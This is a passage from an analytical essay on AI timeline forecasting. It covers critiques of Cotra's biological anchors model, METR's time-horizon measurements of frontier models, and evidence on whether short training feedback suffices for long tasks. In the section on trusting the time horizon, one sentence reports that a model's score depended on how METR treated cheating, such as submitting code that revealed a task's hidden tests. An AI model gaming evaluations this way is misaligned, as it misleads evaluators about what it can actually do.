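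His best-guess median was 2036. The formula gives about 2039 with his values for running cost and rates of progress, but Cotra's spending trend and the medium horizon. Changing only the running cost gives 2044, and changing only the rates gives 2045, so the two corrections matter about equally. By December 2023 he thought even his most aggressive version, with a median of 2032, was too slow. He had also expected slower chip improvement than Cotra did, but later decided he was probably wrong because he had overlooked faster, less precise arithmetic.

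Hobbhahn's other objection was that Cotra gave the rates of progress single values instead of probability distributions, which made the model overconfident. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, which averages 0.37. The medium-horizon date is then either 2066 or 2043, whereas a single rate of 0.37 gives 2051 and doesn't show how early the date could be. Cotra did publish conservative and aggressive versions and a spreadsheet for trying other values, but her main forecast alone gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as many forecasters now consider most likely.

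### Whether the anchors mattered

Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which she assumed would be about 30% a year but was actually about 200%. Her forecasts of spending and prices were fairly close, but she left out the trend towards longer training runs. The review says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but 3.6-fold is the review's own figure for the actual growth of physical compute. Cotra's trends multiply to about 2.3-fold, and Crox gives 2.5-fold for Davidson's model, so both underestimated the growth of effective compute by more than the review suggests.

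The short and long horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, so in 2020 a forecaster who used only one of them would have got a very different date. The review also says that the anchors mattered little, since the difference between the horizons is small compared with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, but seven orders is more than half of that gap. The choice of horizon has less effect on the date now mainly because compute has grown faster than Cotra expected.

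Crox's own results are also evidence that the requirement mattered. When he ran Davidson's model, it predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. He made two changes to the model, and faster growth alone moved the date to late 2034.

The other change lowered the training requirement. Davidson assumed that AI able to do all tasks would take about six orders of magnitude more effective compute to train than AI able to do 1% of them. Crox guessed that the models of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research, and estimated that training them had taken about 10^27 effective FLOP. Together, these implied a requirement of 2 × 10^32 instead of Davidson's 10^36. Lowering the requirement alone moved the date to 2032, at least as large an effect as that of the faster growth. Both changes together moved it to late 2028.

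Crox's forecast, averaged over a wider range of assumptions, was 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches the current mood, but the agreement is weak evidence for the model. The 2.5% figure was a guess based on a few tests and surveys of researchers, and he thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable.

Some critics think the method has so many adjustable inputs that it can produce almost any date. Kokotajlo recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet around the time of the report, changing each value to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, its users might as well admit they start from an intuition and look for values to support it. Kokotajlo said that in his case, working with the model had changed his intuitions instead.

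The model has also produced much later dates. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* used predictions that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, made in a tournament about existential risks. Keeping Cotra's compute requirements but using the superforecasters' predictions for spending, prices and algorithms moved the median from 2050 to about 2090. They expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost about $35 million, with spending then doubling only every 8.4 years.

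This is a problem even for Karnofsky, who uses the method only to judge which dates would be surprising. Someone who trusted the superforecasters' trends would not have been surprised to see no transformative AI by 2060.

However, some of the inputs can now be checked against what happened, which leaves less room to adjust them. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, cost about $400 million. This is more than ten times the superforecasters' prediction and within a factor of three of Cotra's $1 billion. Data on spending and prices therefore rule out the assumptions behind the 2090 date, and estimates of algorithmic progress, although rough, suggest that Cotra's original rate was too low. The compute requirement can't be checked this way, because nobody has yet trained a model that everyone agrees meets the target. Forecasters who accept all the same trends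 can still choose requirements several orders of magnitude apart, which at the current rate of growth puts their dates several years apart.

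## Checking the horizon assumption against the models of 2025 and 2026

The models of 2025 and 2026 give indirect evidence about the feedback horizon, the most uncertain input to the training requirement. Nobody can measure the requirement itself until a model meets it. These models learn largely from tasks with quick feedback, and some can now finish work that takes a person days. If a short horizon is enough, more training of this kind should eventually produce a model that matches humans on every task; otherwise, models should keep failing at work whose results take a long time to appear.

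### METR's time horizon measures something else

The best-known measurement of these models is METR's task-completion time horizon. It rates a finished model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person, whereas the feedback horizon describes training. A model could be trained almost entirely on predictions that take a third of a second each and still have a time horizon of 12 hours.

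The time horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work by itself. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go. A thousand maths problems that take an hour each count as hour-long tasks, not as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

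Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts data between formats, given only examples. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times on each task, and fitted a curve:

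**success rate = σ(β × (log h − log t))**

Here t is how long the task takes people, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%. The horizon was 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for its o3, from 2025. Over the whole period it doubled about every seven months. The task lengths at which models succeeded 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

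In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours. The leading model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. The suite already had few tasks hard enough to test the best models, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

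In November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

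### How far to trust the time horizon

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Analysis choices also matter more as models approach the top of the task suite. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, such as submitting code that revealed a task's hidden tests (METR, 2026).

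A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty for models from 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

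The choice of tasks makes a larger difference. In a note, a METR researcher who helped develop the measure reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR's software tasks are also self-contained, so they suit a newcomer with no knowledge of the project. Kwa and colleagues found that, on real tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. The software tasks also involve no collaboration, although most projects that take people months do. It is unclear what a three-year time horizon would mean, since it could describe a model that works alone for three years or one that gets regular advice from a manager.

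### Why short feedback can produce long work

In 2025, the AI Futures Project used Cotra's feedback horizon to explain why models were bad at long tasks. It guessed that training was perhaps 90% predicting text, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. Practising long tasks as often as short ones would be impossible, because a billion video games at ten hours each would take ten billion hours. People, by contrast, have long projects in their own lives and an evolutionary history of pursuing distant goals.

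Given this explanation, the following year's progress is surprising. The project had extended the seven-month trend and expected day-long horizons in 2028 and week-long ones in 2030, though it noted that the trend might be speeding up. GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about a week in 2026.

One reason a model can progress so quickly is that long tasks consist of many short steps, so a small gain in reliability lets it complete many more of them. A model with a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. If the chance of a mistake falls to 0.1%, it can complete 693 steps with the same probability. A developer can make that improvement with feedback on single steps. This calculation is incomplete, since it implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, whereas the measured ratio is a quarter to a sixth. Tasks of the same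 length clearly differ in difficulty for other reasons.

Models have also become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that 12 of 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 involved repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 by the later model o1. Software is well suited to this kind of recovery because a crash makes it immediately clear that something is wrong.

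Written reasoning also helps, because it lets a model work through a problem in stages and keep track of what it has found. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that GPT-6 Astra's horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. A 40-hour week is 60 to 160 times longer, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ from METR's. Much of the model's ability to do long work therefore seems to come from combining shorter pieces of thought.

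### From a required time horizon to a date

The researcher Richard Ngo came up with the idea of rating AI by the length of human tasks. On his scale, a one-minute AGI outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a minute to do each task, and a one-month AGI outperforms most who have a month of working time, about 167 hours. Ngo thought a one-month AGI would have to be better than people at writing large applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries.

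Ngo's scale is stricter than METR's. It covers cognitive tasks generally and requires the AI to do better than people, whereas METR's covers mostly software tasks and requires the AI to succeed half the time. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a week on METR's scale therefore doesn't make it a one-week AGI on Ngo's.

Kwa and colleagues nevertheless used a month as their target, partly because a new employee takes about that long to become useful. The AI Futures Project built a more elaborate model around the same idea. It starts with an assumed time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, extends the relationship between horizon and effective compute to estimate the compute required, and projects when a developer will have that much.

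Suppose the best model has an 80% horizon of 8 hours and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one work year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 250 times as long, or about eight doublings, which would take 32 months at four months each. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it grows about 550-fold in that time, so an Automated Coder would need about 550 times the current model's effective compute.

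Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one in the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update. In this example, AI reaches the lower requirement only six months sooner. The shape of the trend matters much more. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, eight doublings take 23 months instead of 32, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. According to the METR note, changing only the assumed shape of the trend can move the project's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

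In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred a new method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers.

Their newest forecast relies on yet other evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

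Their main reason is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues attribute a speed-up of about 1.7 times to AI itself. Even with the most aggressive settings, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. When they keep only the model runs that match this speed-up, the median date is February 2027, while simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028. Outsiders can't fully assess this evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative.

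The AI Futures model has no term for the feedback horizon. It assumes that whatever has lengthened time horizons or sped up research so far will keep working, so it can't show whether developers will eventually need slower feedback. Three other comparisons are more directly relevant to that question.

### Has training compute reached the short-horizon total?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

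Cotra's totals are for 2020 methods, so comparing them with 10^26 means adjusting for six years of better algorithms. The gain over that period is about 47,000-fold (6^6) if algorithms improve sixfold a year, or about 730-fold (3^6) if they improve threefold. The table also includes Cotra's own assumption that algorithms halve the compute requirement every three years.

| Algorithmic progress | 10^26 FLOP in 2020 terms | Short-horizon median ÷ this | Medium-horizon median ÷ this |
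|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 3 years | 4 × 10^26 | 25,000 | 75 million |
| Threefold a year | 7 × 10^28 | 140 | 400,000 |
| Sixfold a year | 5 × 10^30 | 2 | 6,400 |

If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a training run of 10^26 FLOP is, after adjusting for that progress, within a factor of about two of the short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP. Under the short-horizon hypothesis, the chance that this much compute is already enough to match humans on all tasks would be a little under half. No current model matches humans on all tasks. A forecaster who believed in short horizons should have thought this outcome slightly more likely than not, and one who believed in medium horizons would have been nearly certain of it. The absence of such a model so far therefore favours medium horizons over short ones by less than a factor of two, and hardly at all if efficiency improves threefold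 a year.

The lifetime anchor does worse in this comparison. Its median was 10^28, and Anthropic's compute is now 7 times that at the slower rate and nearly 500 times that at the faster one.

The adjustment probably exaggerates how close developers are. Cotra's totals already allowed for whatever researchers could design in two to five years of trying, so the adjustment may count some of the six years' progress twice. If we count four years of sixfold annual gains instead of six, 10^26 FLOP becomes 1.3 × 10^29, and the short-horizon median is almost 80 times larger than that. Many of the Claude models also used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP.

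Better algorithms and shorter horizons also overlap. If researchers replace a slow reward with a quick one, the same capability takes less compute, and the saving appears in the data as algorithmic progress. Part of the 47,000-fold gain could therefore be a fall in H. The comparison can show that developers are approaching the short-horizon total, but not which input made that possible.

### The video-game prediction

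Cotra's report also contains a smaller prediction that is easier to test. She estimated what it would cost to train a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. The model would have 3 × 10^9 parameters, perform about 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and have a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds.

**Episodes: 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^10**

**Training compute: 10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP**

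With the 10^11 misprinted as the parameter count in her formula, the total would be 4 × 10^26, about 16 times too high.

Developers could have afforded a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP years ago. Google used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train PaLM in 2022, which is equivalent to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2020 terms if training efficiency tripled each year. But nobody is known to have trained a model on 65 billion hours of unfamiliar games, and general models didn't acquire the skill as a by-product of their training until several years after PaLM.

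The closest test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it without wasting too many moves. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* reported that people could solve all of them and that leading models scored under 1%. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave a score of 99.9%.

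That score counts against Cotra's argument for long horizons. She thought developers might have to train models separately in how to learn, with feedback only after each attempt at learning something. General models now learn new games during play, without any change to their parameters, and no developer is known to have run anything like 65 billion hour-long episodes to teach them this ability.

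The score doesn't directly test the figure of 2 × 10^25. In 2020 terms, a run of 10^26 FLOP is 3,600 to 230,000 times larger than that, but the same compute also trains everything else the model can do. Developers haven't said how much of their training resembled these games, and they had several months to prepare after the benchmark came out. ARC-AGI-3 is also easier in some ways than the games Cotra had in mind, since turn-based puzzles need no quick reactions. Cotra's proposed test, a puzzle game with no score until the player solves a level, would be more informative if a developer published the compute used to learn it.

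### How much training now has a long horizon

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on whole coding and research tasks, which should raise the average horizon. The size of the increase depends on what share of training these tasks take up and how long each attempt lasts. Leading developers generally don't publish either number.

Indirect evidence suggests that the share was modest until recently. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes part of the fast growth in time horizons to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending and can no longer grow faster than total spending. The November doubling time of 3.6 months is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, the same rate the post described, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then.

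The published experiments with smaller models used attempts of about 10 to 75 turns. Leading developers probably use longer ones. If an agent reads and writes a million tokens in one attempt, the attempt lasts about 250,000 subjective seconds at four tokens per second, or nearly three days. This is well within Cotra's medium range, even if the attempt takes only a few hours of clock time.

We can still put a limit on the average horizon without knowing the exact share. Suppose text prediction has a horizon of 0.3 seconds, and a fraction s of all the model's experience comes from long tasks scored only at the end. There are so few long attempts compared with word predictions that they barely change the number of episodes. The average horizon is then

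**H = 0.3 / (1 − s) seconds**

If half of all experience comes from long tasks, the average horizon H is 0.6 seconds. At 90% it is 3 seconds, and at 99% it is 30 seconds, about the middle of the short range. To reach 1,000 seconds, where the medium range begins, long tasks would have to supply 99.97% of all experience. So any model that gets even 1% of its experience from ordinary text prediction has a short average horizon, however long its other tasks are.

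The number of long attempts is also far below what the formula would require if every episode had to be long. Suppose a developer uses half of a 10^26 FLOP run for million-token attempts by a model with 10^11 parameters. Generating each token and training on it takes about 8 FLOP per parameter, so each attempt takes 8 × 10^17 FLOP. Half the run is enough for about 60 million attempts, while the formula requires 1.1 trillion episodes for a model this size.

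So the models that now do days of human work almost certainly had short average horizons. But the few long episodes can matter more than the average suggests. If the model learned to plan and to recover from mistakes through those 60 million attempts, text prediction alone wouldn't have been enough, and harder jobs might need many more attempts.

### What models still fail at

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), from OpenAI, gives the most detailed figures on real work. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

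Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons for the same models are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. His numbers put OpenAI's internal 80% horizon at about 12 minutes, which is much worse than a time horizon of a week would suggest. He considers the objection that some tasks people give agents are impossible, which would lower the success rate at every task length.

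If agents succeed on almost half of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon is around two hours, roughly ten times their 80% horizon. On METR's original tasks the ratio was four to six, so success on real work seems to fall more slowly as tasks get longer. These estimates are rough and come from different mixtures of tasks, but they suggest that length matters less in real work than other things, such as whether the agent knows the company's code and whether anyone has stated clearly what they want.

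Work that requires judgement is harder still for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

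Models can also be inconsistent on a single task. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

### Whether a longer feedback horizon would close the gaps

The METR note gives failures of perception as one reason that models do so much worse at using a computer by sight than at software. A longer feedback horizon doesn't explain these failures, because a training program can score an answer about a picture at once, which makes the horizon as short as it is for text. More images, better designs for processing them or larger models seem more likely to help. Fixing inconsistent results doesn't require slow feedback either, since a developer can run the same task ten times and compare the outcomes.

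OpenAI's figures are mixed. Code that serves models to users is fairly quick to test, yet it had the lowest success rate of the kinds of work mentioned above. This suggests that the problem was missing context or the difficulty of the work rather than slow feedback. The overall success rate also doubled in seven months. Such rapid improvement would be surprising if agents had been failing mainly because they needed feedback from much longer projects, although OpenAI could have lengthened its training tasks during that time.

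The feedback horizon looks most relevant to judgement. It can take months to find out whether a research direction was a good one, and reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. But delay is only one of the problems. METR's staff didn't need to run the AI-designed tests for a year to tell that they weren't useful. Developers could train on expert assessments like this, but expert time is expensive and experts make mistakes. For philosophical arguments, waiting longer wouldn't reveal the right answer.

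There is therefore a strong case that short horizons suffice for a large part of cognitive work. Models with short average horizons already write software that would take people days, and they learn unfamiliar games. Several of their clearest weaknesses are unrelated to delayed feedback. If short horizons do suffice, developers need between 2 and 140 times more effective compute than a 10^26 FLOP run to reach the short-horizon median. If physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, a twofold increase would take a few months with sixfold annual algorithmic progress, and a 140-fold increase would take about two years with threefold progress.

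The opposing argument is that this evidence comes from the tasks where short horizons should work best. METR's suite is mostly software tasks that are scored automatically. Nobody has shown a model running an organisation for a year, building professional expertise from its own results, or choosing research projects that turn out well. If such work needs a medium average horizon, the median requirement is 6,400 to 400,000 times the effective compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. At the same growth rates, reaching that level would take about three to five and a half years. It could take longer if the training episodes have to happen in the real world, where a developer can't speed them up.

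Current failures fit the first reading somewhat better, because most occur on tasks short enough to practise in large numbers. The second reading could still be true, since a model that misreads pictures and misunderstands instructions will fail at year-long work whether or not it also lacks long-term judgement. A better test would be to train two copies of a model with the same compute, give only one of them feedback from projects that take weeks, and then compare them on new projects of the same kind.
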